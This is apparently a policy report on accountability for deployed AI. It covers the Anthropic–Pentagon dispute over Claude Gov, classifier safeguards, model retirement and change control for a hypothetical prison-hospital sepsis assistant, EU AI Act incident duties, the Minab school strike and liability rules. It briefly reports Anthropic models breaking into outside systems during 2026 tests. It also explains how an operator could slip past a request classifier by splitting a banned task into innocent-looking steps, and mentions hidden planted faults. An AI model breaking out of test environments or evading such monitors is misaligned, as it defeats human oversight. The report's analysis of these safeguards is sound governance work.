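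This argument supports the ban on autonomous weapons better than the ban on surveillance. Tests can help show whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer, but whether the government should use AI to combine legally obtained data about millions of Americans is mainly a question of law and values. Anthropic does have a technical point about surveillance, since the model might collect more than its user intended, but a more accurate model wouldn't satisfy people who object to mass surveillance on principle. Anthropic also described the limits as part of its deeply held values.

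Anyone who bans a use because a model is unreliable should also specify what evidence would end the ban. Models improve quickly, and a limit that was reasonable for one version may be wrong for the next. Anthropic and the department could have agreed on a test with a pass mark and an outside examiner, which would have shifted their argument from who had a veto to the test results.

Anthropic also has incomplete knowledge, because it can't see how soldiers and analysts use Claude Gov. The department tests the model on prompts that resemble its real tasks, so it may know more about how well the model does on those tasks. Anthropic knows more about how the model might fail on other tasks, so each side needs the other's information to judge the model's readiness well.

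Anthropic's larger difficulty is enforcing its limits. When its models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, the company could search its own records, but it has no such records for Claude Gov. It can ask its partners what happened, but its question about the January operation became one of the department's reasons for excluding it. Other providers may conclude that it is safer not to ask. If they also have no access, they will rarely learn that their limits aren't being followed.

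### Safeguards that don't depend on a promise

A contract only protects people if someone notices a breach and can take it to court, and both are unlikely on a classified network. Officials can also change, and the new officials' lawyers may interpret the same words differently. OpenAI's approach is meant to solve this problem by using a classifier to check each request, however current officials interpret the contract. On this view, a company that accepts "all lawful uses" but runs its own safeguards may have more influence than a company with strict terms and no access.

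How well this works depends on what a classifier can recognise. It is probably good at catching an explicit request for something forbidden. But an analyst's request to match a list of telephone numbers with a list of addresses looks the same whether the people are foreign spies or American protesters. Similarly, a request to label vehicles in a photograph doesn't show whether a person will check the labels before a missile is fired. Cleared staff could help if they can see the wider operation, but an operator could still split a banned task into many innocent-looking requests.

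The safeguards also depend on the contract more than the argument suggests. OpenAI can run them only as long as the department lets it, and the department could demand different terms at the next renewal or, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, threaten to designate the company. Technical safeguards can therefore keep working during a disagreement about what the contract means, but may not last once it ends.

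OpenAI's arrangement exposes the department to some of the risk that the department attributed to Anthropic. Michael feared that a supplier could change how its technology behaved during an operation. Anthropic can't do that to Claude Gov, but a company that runs and updates classifiers around a live model could, either deliberately or through a faulty update. The department may reasonably trust OpenAI more because OpenAI accepted the contract term, but the arrangement gives OpenAI more technical power to interrupt the department's work.

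The department could reduce this risk without removing the safeguards. It could test every classifier update in staging before the update goes live, keep the previous version ready and require OpenAI to explain any block within a set time. Each of these measures would also slow OpenAI's response to misuse. An hour's delay in restoring a blocked request may be acceptable for an office tool but isn't for missile defence, so a missile defence system probably shouldn't depend on a remote classifier at all.

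### Leaving the decision to Congress or an examiner

A private contract is an odd place to set limits on government surveillance of citizens. The people affected aren't parties to it, and most will never see it. If the department dislikes one supplier's terms, it can switch to another, as Hegseth pointed out to Anthropic. A law would bind the department whichever model it used, and no company would lose business by following it. Amodei's claim that existing surveillance law wasn't written for AI is also a reason to ask Congress to update that law.

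Congress may take years to pass a law, and its definition of autonomous warfare may not suit the next generation of models. It also depends on the executive branch for information about classified programmes. Section 3252 was supposed to guarantee some of that information, but Hegseth's letters to the committees left out the required discussion and he went ahead anyway, and a duty to inform Congress does little if officials can act before it responds.

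An independent examiner with the right clearances could read a sample of prompts, check the monitor's scores and test whether the model refuses work it should do. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a similar role for major weapons and must report to Congress. The recent cuts to that office show how easily the government can weaken such an examiner without changing the law. An examiner would also need staff who understand language models, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies it would examine.

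These proposals suit different parts of the dispute. Congress is best placed to decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, since that question doesn't depend much on which model it uses. An examiner is better placed to decide whether a particular model is reliable enough to help select targets. Neither can decide in the middle of an operation whether to trust the model's answer, so that has to remain the commander's job. The provider would still have to disclose every failure it knows about, and it should be free to refuse a contract without being punished.

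### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders know more about Claude Gov than about most classified systems because the department and Anthropic went to court. The department runs the network and had a strong motive to contradict Anthropic's account of its access, but it eventually stopped disputing that account. This is much better evidence than a company's description of its own product, though it isn't an inspection. OpenAI's account hasn't been tested in a similar dispute.

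The court record describes what Anthropic can't do, but even it contains almost nothing about how the department uses Claude. Outsiders can't see whether anyone reads the monitor's risk scores or what happens after a high one. The monitor can't intervene, so it is useful only if someone with authority looks at the scores. Testing the public version of Claude wouldn't fill this gap either. The CDC episode shows that a commercial version may refuse prompts that a government version is meant to answer.

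| Claim | What outsiders can rely on now | What a cleared examiner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't reach a delivered model | Sworn statements that the government didn't rebut | Network connections and accounts |
| The department respects the two bans | The department's word | A sample of prompts and all high risk scores |
| OpenAI runs and updates its safeguards | OpenAI's word | Dated update records and staff access logs |
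| OpenAI's safeguards catch misuse | OpenAI's word | Test requests for banned tasks, including tasks split into small steps |
| The model contains no planted fault | The department's approval after its tests | Training records and the model itself, though a well-hidden fault could still escape |

Much of this could be public without revealing any operation. The examiner could publish how many prompts the sample included, how many high scores somebody followed up, how often a safeguard blocked legitimate work and how long that work took to restore. It could also report whether anyone had broken a ban, even if the details had to stay secret. The contract has to give the examiner access before the system goes live, because neither the provider nor the department has much reason to offer it after something has gone wrong.

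## Who must act when the system changes or fails after it goes live?

The prison hospital's medical director approves one version of the sepsis assistant, for use on a ward with particular patients and staff. Any of these may change the following week. Whoever makes the change usually knows about it first and must tell the others, and the hospital must then decide how much of its testing to repeat.

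*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that this assumption fails for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. One of its examples is a vending machine business that Anthropic had Claude run. An improved version did well in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

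The hospital's own changes are the easiest to overlook, because they don't arrive with a version number.

| Change | Who knows first | What the hospital should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory replaces or retires the model | Laboratory | Accuracy tests on the ward's notes; choice of alert threshold |
| The integrator rewords the prompt or adds a tool | Integrator | Accuracy tests; attempts at forbidden actions |
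| The hospital introduces a new admission form | Hospital records manager | Comparison of the test notes with the ward's notes |
| The prison opens a wing for older prisoners | Prison governor | Estimates of the sepsis rate and the number of alerts |
| Agency nurses take over the night shift | Ward manager | Training with a true alert, a false one and an outage |

### Services that change and copies that stay the same

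If the laboratory runs the model as a service, it can correct a fault for every customer on the same day. It can also change behaviour that the hospital has already tested.

A delivered copy, as with Claude Gov, doesn't change by itself, so the hospital's test results stay valid for longer. But if the laboratory discovers that the model confuses two antibiotics, the copy on the ward will keep confusing them until the laboratory supplies a new version, the host installs it and the hospital tests it. Somebody at the hospital therefore has to read the laboratory's and integrator's safety notices, probably on a computer outside the closed cloud, and decide whether to ask for the update.

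Customers of a service can get some of the same stability through version pinning, which means choosing one version of the model and staying on it. Varshney (2026), a Microsoft moderator answering a customer's question, explains that a deployment on Microsoft's Azure cloud can either move to each new default version automatically or stay on one version until it retires. Pinning therefore only postpones the change. It also covers only the model, so the assistant may still behave differently if the integrator rewrites the prompt.

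### How much notice providers give

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, down from at least six months in an earlier version of the policy. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Requests to a retired model fail, so any product that still depends on it stops working.

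OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It can also retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice for several dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained that this was "without required notice". OpenAI may count dated versions as specialised variants, but the examples of such variants in its policy are chat, coding and research models.

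OpenAI shuts down a retrained model along with the model it came from. An integrator that had retrained GPT-4.1 on nurses' notes would lose its version on 14 January 2027. To retrain a successor on OpenAI's self-service platform, it would have to start before 6 January, when the platform stops accepting new training jobs.

Hosts may retire models on their own timetables, as Amazon Bedrock does with Claude. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, normally gives 14 days' notice, though it may adjust this to match the provider's schedule.

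Microsoft retires a model in its government cloud 18 months after the model's commercial launch and notifies customers at least 60 days before retirement. Customers can try the replacement in the commercial cloud about 90 days before retirement, but in the government cloud only about 30 days before. If the prison hospital's notes must stay in the government cloud, the hospital has about a month to test the replacement on them.

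Many Azure deployments then upgrade automatically. When Microsoft retired a version of GPT-4o in its government cloud on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-4.1 wherever it had a matching service. In the commercial cloud, Microsoft may upgrade a deployment before customers can get the new version separately in that region, so they may be unable to test it there first. Automatic upgrades prevent outages, but for a sepsis assistant an outage may be safer than an untested model. Nurses will notice an outage and go back to their own observations, but they may not notice a worse model if the screen looks the same.

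The hospital may not receive the notice. Microsoft writes to the owner of the cloud subscription. Anthropic emails customers who use its own API but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves. If the integrator holds the account, the hospital depends on the integrator to pass the news on. For example, the automation software company Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two Claude models would fail after that date, and listed replacements. The hospital's contract should require such a warning and reserve part of the notice period for the hospital's own tests.

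### What the hospital can test in a month

A month is too short to measure accuracy on new patients, because the ward may see only about three cases of sepsis. The hospital can learn more by keeping a set of past cases and running the old and new models on them, much as OpenAI recommends doing with representative requests.

The hospital should compare the results case by case as well as in total. Suppose the old and new models each flag 27 of 30 stored sepsis cases. The new model may catch the three that the old one missed but miss three others. Nurses who have learned which kinds of cases the old model misses would then be watching the wrong patients.

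The integrator may need to revise its prompts before this test, because a prompt written for one model may work poorly with another. It may also have to replace settings that are no longer available. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026, for example, removed temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. An integrator that had lowered the temperature to make alerts more consistent has to find another way to do so.

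### Changes that the US regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for some changes before they make them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current guidance on doing this for devices with AI. The plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects (Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

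The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. After that, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. Other changes may still need a new application.

If the FDA regulated the sepsis assistant as a device, the integrator would be the manufacturer and the plan would be the integrator's.

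| Change | Does it need a new FDA review? |
|---|---|
| The integrator retrains the assistant as the plan describes | No |
| The integrator makes a significant change outside the plan | Probably |
| The integrator switches to the laboratory's next model | Not if the plan covers the switch |
| The hospital retrains the assistant itself | The integrator's plan doesn't authorise this |

Switching to the laboratory's next model is the hardest change to plan for, because the integrator would have to describe a model that doesn't exist yet. The integrator could commit to tests and pass marks, but the FDA might want to know more about the model. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards, so its approach may change.

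The idea is spreading to other countries. An international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans (RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The EU's AI Act also doesn't count planned changes as substantial modifications.

These plans save the manufacturer from repeated applications, but they don't show that a particular ward is ready for the change. An approved update could reach the prison hospital without anybody testing it on the nurses' notes, unless the hospital insists on a test.

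### Monitoring and logs under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties after launch will apply to the sepsis assistant from August 2028. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current Article 26, which sets out the duties of the deployer, here the hospital. The hospital must monitor the assistant as the instructions describe and give the integrator relevant information. If it has reason to think the assistant may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the assistant and, without undue delay, inform the integrator or distributor and the national regulator.

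The hospital must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It should probably keep them longer, because an inquest into a prisoner's death may begin after that. The model may also have been retired by then. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but the hospital couldn't use them to repeat the test. In the closed cloud, the host could keep its own copy if the laboratory's licence allows it.

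Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but the article gives the provider no express right to demand a deployer's logs. An integrator that wants regular figures from a closed institution should require them in the contract. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the provider's monitoring plan, including a template.

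Monitoring by the provider is valuable because a small hospital sees too few cases to notice a decline quickly. Suppose the ward has three sepsis cases every month, and a new model lowers the assistant's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The chance that it misses at least two of the three rises from

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% to 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2%.

A hospital that investigated only after two misses in a month would take nearly three months on average to react. If the integrator collected results from ten such hospitals, it would see monthly misses rise from about 3 to about 12, which is hard to overlook. The hospital should also investigate each miss, because a single note may show the cause.

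### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national regulator as soon as it finds that the system caused the incident or probably did. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The Act also sets final deadlines, counted from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

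| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report.

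The Act doesn't define "immediately" or explain when a provider counts as unreachable. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes 24 hours for both, so a deployer would have a day to inform the provider and the provider would have a day to answer. The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2025 but published only this draft in September 2025. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the Act's July 2026 amendments.

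In one of the draft's examples, which closely resembles the sepsis case, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The European Commission counts this as harm that the system caused indirectly. But the draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. The integrator might therefore argue that the nurses' shorthand was such an error, and the hospital could reply that the shorthand was predictable to anyone who had visited a ward.

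For medical devices, Article 73 requires a report only if the incident breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. Injuries and deaths are reported under medical device law instead. The sepsis assistant is a medical device, so the deadlines in the table would rarely apply to it. The draft also requires a report only if the breach interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale. If the assistant missed sepsis more often in prisoners of one ethnic group, a single hospital would probably have too few cases to show this.

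### Police data that the provider may never see

Articles 26 and 72 both exempt the "sensitive operational data" of law enforcement authorities that deploy AI systems. A police force doesn't have to give such data to the provider, and the provider's monitoring doesn't have to cover it.

The exception is understandable, because if a police force sent a software company the photographs from an unsolved case, a leak could warn the suspect. But it can also leave the provider without the evidence it needs to correct a fault. Suppose a face recognition system matches the wrong man to a burglar. The provider may learn that the match was wrong without seeing either photograph. It then can't tell whether the cause was poor lighting, an old picture or a weakness with certain faces, and other police forces will go on using the same system.

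The regulator might not see the evidence either. Police who use face recognition on recorded images must document each use and show the file to the regulator on request, but they can leave out sensitive operational data. Data protection authorities keep their separate powers over police data.

The exception covers the data, so the police probably still have to tell the provider that an incident happened. They could also try to reproduce the fault with photographs of volunteers and send those to the provider. This would protect the investigation and give the provider material for examining the fault.

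The exception for sensitive operational data covers only some prison records. A prison counts as a law enforcement authority, but under the definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the data must relate to preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, and its disclosure must be one that could harm criminal proceedings. A note about a stabbing that the police are investigating might meet this definition, but an ordinary note about a prisoner's temperature doesn't. The prison hospital therefore can't use the exception to withhold all its sepsis records, although data protection law and prison security still restrict what it may send.

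### A missed case at the prison hospital

Suppose the prison hospital is in the EU and the year is 2029. Twelve days ago, the host replaced a retiring model in the closed cloud. The integrator repeated its standard tests, but nobody repeated the hospital's. The new model ignores "H+D", the night nurses' shorthand for "hot and drowsy", which the old model recognized.

| Time | What happens | Who acts |
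|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | A nurse writes "H+D" in a patient's notes, and the assistant gives no alert | Nobody |
| 02:00 | A nurse on a routine round finds the patient confused, with low blood pressure | The nurse calls the doctor, who begins treatment |
| 02:50 | The doctor asks why there was no alert | The nurse in charge switches off the assistant and has staff check every patient |
| 03:15 | The duty manager learns of the case | The duty manager stops the assistant on other wards and tells the host to preserve all logs and versions |
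| 07:30 | The clinical safety lead traces the note through the logs | The lead looks for other notes since the change that contain "H+D" |
| 09:00 | The hospital concludes that the assistant probably contributed to serious harm | The lead phones the integrator, then informs the regulator |
| 13:00 | The integrator asks for examples | The data protection and security officers decide what may leave the hospital |
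| 16:00 | The integrator reproduces the fault with made-up notes | The integrator warns its other customers and the laboratory |
| 09:00 the next day | If the integrator still hasn't answered the first call | The hospital prepares to report in its place |

The routine round reveals the problem. If the hospital had cut these rounds after installing the assistant, the patient might not have been found until morning. Even after finding the patient, the nurses could easily treat the sepsis without asking about the missing alert. The hospital should therefore check the assistant's alerts for every patient treated for sepsis, whether or not anyone complains.

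The nurse in charge knows when a patient is ill and can switch off an assistant in the closed cloud. The host can also stop it, but has no way of knowing that a patient is ill. The integrator and the laboratory cannot stop it.

A hurried repair might destroy evidence, though switching the assistant off doesn't. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates, changed settings and edited log files as possible alterations. The host should therefore copy the current version and its settings before anyone restores an older version.

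Nobody holds a complete record, so the clinical safety lead needs the host's log, the assistant's log and the patient's record to show that the note reached the model and that the model did not use it.

The host stores some of these records but shouldn't release them without the hospital's instructions. The clinical safety lead can tell the integrator at once that the new model seems to ignore "H+D", because that fact doesn't identify anyone. The data protection and security officers must approve sharing the patient's full notes. If the parties agreed before launch which facts staff may share by phone, the integrator can start work that morning instead of waiting for the officers' decision.

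The integrator reports the injury under medical device law. MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* (2025), guidance from a group of EU device authorities, treats the device's manufacturer as the provider under the AI Act, so the integrator holds both roles. The hospital must still inform the integrator and the regulator under Article 26, which has no exception for medical devices.

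The host may be unable to return to the old model if the laboratory has withdrawn it. The integrator could make its software expand "H+D" into full words before the note reaches the new model, which is faster than waiting for a better model. Because this changes the assistant again, the hospital has to test the assistant on the ward's own notes before the medical director allows nurses to switch it back on.

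## Where does accountability get lost?

An accountability gap is a harm or duty for which no single party has the obligation, the knowledge and the power to act. Four faults can cause such a gap.

| Gap | What is wrong | Example from the prison hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Missing duty | Nobody has to act | No law or contract requires anyone to test the assistant on the night nurses' notes |
| Missing information | The party with the duty can't see the problem | The integrator has to monitor the assistant but receives no logs from the closed cloud |
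| Missing power | The party that sees the problem can't correct it | The laboratory learns that its model confuses two antibiotics but can't reach the copy on the ward |
| Diluted responsibility | So many parties contributed that each can blame the others | A patient dies after a vague warning, a hurried test and a busy night shift |

These faults often occur together, but they need different fixes. An integrator whose contract requires it to monitor the assistant can't do so if the logs never leave the closed cloud. The fault was different in the 2026 break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where apparently nobody was responsible for confirming that the test environment was sealed.

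### Many hands and the last person to touch the system

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials shape a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming only the person at the top or blaming the whole organisation. He preferred to judge each official by their contribution, and to excuse those who acted in genuine ignorance or under compulsion. Nearly everyone in an AI supply chain has one of these excuses, as when the laboratory didn't know about the nurses' shorthand and the nurses couldn't change the software.

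Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and obscure error messages all contributed. Nissenbaum also warned that people blame the computer to avoid blaming anyone, and that companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

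Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the control room operators, although a light on their panel had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed.

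The night nurse could easily become a crumple zone in the prison hospital. The integrator's instructions probably tell nurses to use their own clinical judgement, which makes the nurse formally responsible for every patient the assistant misses. But the nurse didn't choose the assistant, can't see why it gave no warning and may have thirty other patients. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI's suggestions may eventually stop judging them independently. If that happens, the employer should first look at the workload and the training.

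*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) helps explain why information goes missing. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers but knows little about anyone beyond them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon". The prison hospital can see only as far as the integrator.

### Who appears in the incident records

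The public record often leaves out who built or used a system that caused harm. An earlier edition of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* listed the developer as unknown for almost half of reported incidents.

In a more detailed study, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They used a language model to identify the deployer, provider and upstream provider (the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm occurred) from each incident's records and linked articles. Every label had to be supported by an exact quotation, and a party was marked as unknown if the reports didn't point to anyone in particular.

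On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels closely matched a human coder's. A second model agreed with the first more consistently about providers than about deployers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. This may mean that news reports make it harder to tell who used a system than who made it.

The study mainly examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. It compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Coders had identified a provider or deployer that files with the SEC for every one of these incidents, so they can't show how often identification fails. The main results also don't include an overall rate for each party.

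In the larger set, 1,706 of 3,828 incidents in which somebody misused AI, such as scams with faked videos, had no provider or deployer named in the records (about 45%). Upstream providers rarely appeared. When Allmendinger and colleagues included them, the main analysis gained only 53 incidents. This may be because faulty components rarely cause harm, or because reporters rarely trace failures back to them.

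In one of the 1,901 cases, from December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The record lists Amazon as the deployer but not the robot's maker. If the robot had a design fault, another warehouse with the same model couldn't have learned of it from this record.

In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company never disclosed the type of risk involved, either before or after the incident. Companies had warned of that type of risk in advance in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss how AI differs from other products. For example, a provider can change a model without telling the deployer.

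Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), and the databases depend heavily on the press. A journalist can interview injured warehouse workers, but can't easily find out what happened on a classified network or in a prison. Incidents in such places are probably underrepresented, so a low count there is poor evidence of safety.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives death counts from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children.

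Reports agree most clearly that the US was using old information. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on the Pentagon's preliminary findings, which held the US responsible for the strike. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still showed it that way. The newspaper's own analysis found that the school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The United Nations also blames outdated target data and considers the strike a war crime, according to heise online's *UN* (2026).

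An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems didn't exchange the information.

AI's part is much less clear. The US military used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help choose targets. Palantir has been the main company behind Maven since Google withdrew in 2018, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the military relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Their statements describe the whole campaign and don't show that Maven suggested the school.

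The strongest reported link comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. As Erfan relays it, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. Some accounts reduced these factors to a single cause. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* blames Palantir's AI in its headline, but its text says only that excessive use of Maven contributed. The OECD incident database's AI-written entry, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), says Maven directly contributed to the strike, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* more cautiously says the system was "reportedly implicated". Allmendinger and colleagues drew incidents from both databases, so they depend on entries like these.

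Accounts of Claude's role also conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that, according to the findings available at the time, a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive in selecting the target.

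Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). By November, the company was promoting its work on civilian protection (TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026). In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web). His answer is consistent with Anthropic's lack of access to models it has delivered, but it also means the company can't say whether its product was involved.

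Having a person make the decision doesn't guarantee that it is made carefully. Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. One person considering 1,000 options over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. The actual time could be much longer, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some targets years earlier. But even a careful officer could have approved the school if the screen showed a military building and nothing prompted a check against newer images.

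| Question | Best public evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Was the target information out of date? | Press accounts of the investigation say so | Who had to update it, and when anyone last checked |
| Did anyone notice the school? | An analyst reportedly flagged changes in 2019 | Whether anyone who read the note could have removed the target |
| Did Maven suggest the school? | Officials reportedly list overreliance on AI among several factors | What Maven showed about the building |
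| Was Claude involved? | Accounts conflict | Any prompts and answers about the school |
| Did a person approve the strike? | NDTV and Amodei say people make the final decision | What that person saw, and for how long |

Congress has asked some of these questions. In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target (Air Force Times). Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to discuss AI's role while the investigation was under way (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported that military leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence tied to the strike (Egypt Independent,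 2026, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

Bloomberg reported in October that top officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The Pentagon still hadn't released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

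If the Los Angeles Times account is right, the case involved missing information, because the analyst knew about the change and the people choosing targets apparently didn't. It may also have involved missing power, because the analyst may have been unable to correct the list. There was a missing duty too if nobody was required to recheck old entries before a strike. Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out whether anyone was, and prevents Palantir and Anthropic from publicly proving or disproving that their products contributed.

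### Who pays an injured person?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network. An injured person has to show a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

If a defect in the sepsis assistant harms a patient, the patient can claim from the integrator as the manufacturer, and also from the laboratory if a fault in the model caused the defect. When both are liable, each owes the full amount, so the patient doesn't have to work out their shares. A hospital that only uses the assistant isn't liable under the Directive, though it may be liable for negligence under national law. If the hospital substantially modifies the assistant, it may take on a manufacturer's liability, much as it can become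 a provider under the AI Act.

The parties could still argue over whether failing to read the nurses' shorthand is a defect. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. The integrator would probably argue that the shorthand was unusual, and the patient's lawyer would reply that nurses everywhere abbreviate.

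The Directive also helps claimants by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the order covers only evidence the company has at its disposal. If the logs never left the closed cloud, the integrator may have little to disclose and may therefore escape the presumption. The patient would then have to seek the logs from the hospital under national rules.

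A manufacturer can't use a contract to reduce what it owes the injured person, but contracts still affect who ultimately pays. Many software contracts cap a supplier's liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Some add an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose a court awards the patient €1 million and the integrator pays. If the laboratory's contract caps its liability at €50,000, the integrator may be unable to recover more than that, even if the model caused most of the harm. The patient benefits if they can claim directly from the laboratory, because a small integrator might go bankrupt.

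US federal agencies have less freedom to share losses by contract. The Anti-Deficiency Act generally prevents them from promising an open-ended indemnity, because they can't commit money that Congress hasn't approved.

### The US government contractor defence

A company that supplies the US military may not have to pay for a defective design. The Supreme Court set the main rule in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned because he couldn't open the escape hatch. The supplier has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

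The rule suits a helicopter hatch better than a language model, because nobody can specify a general-purpose model's answer to every prompt the way an engineer can specify which way a hatch opens. A provider could argue that the Department of War tests and approves each version of Claude Gov. A court might reply that testing a finished product is different from approving its design in detail.

The warning requirement is meant to stop suppliers from hiding dangers, but it covers only dangers the supplier knows about. A provider that studies how its model fails has more to disclose than one that doesn't, so the rule could reward ignorance unless a court decides that the provider never met the first two conditions.

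Victims of a military strike face a further obstacle. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Some of the families sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because they arose from combat. The US later compensated Iranian families through a settlement with Iran. Families in Minab would probably have similar difficulty suing in the US, even if they could prove that software had contributed. However, a court today might rule differently.

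### Does shared liability make companies more careful?

Liability can make each party check its suppliers. An integrator that may have to pay for a defect in the model has good reason to choose a careful lab and insist on seeing its test results. Disclosure can have a similar effect. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes the argument that requiring businesses to disclose incidents gives everyone upstream more reason to fix faults before they cause harm.

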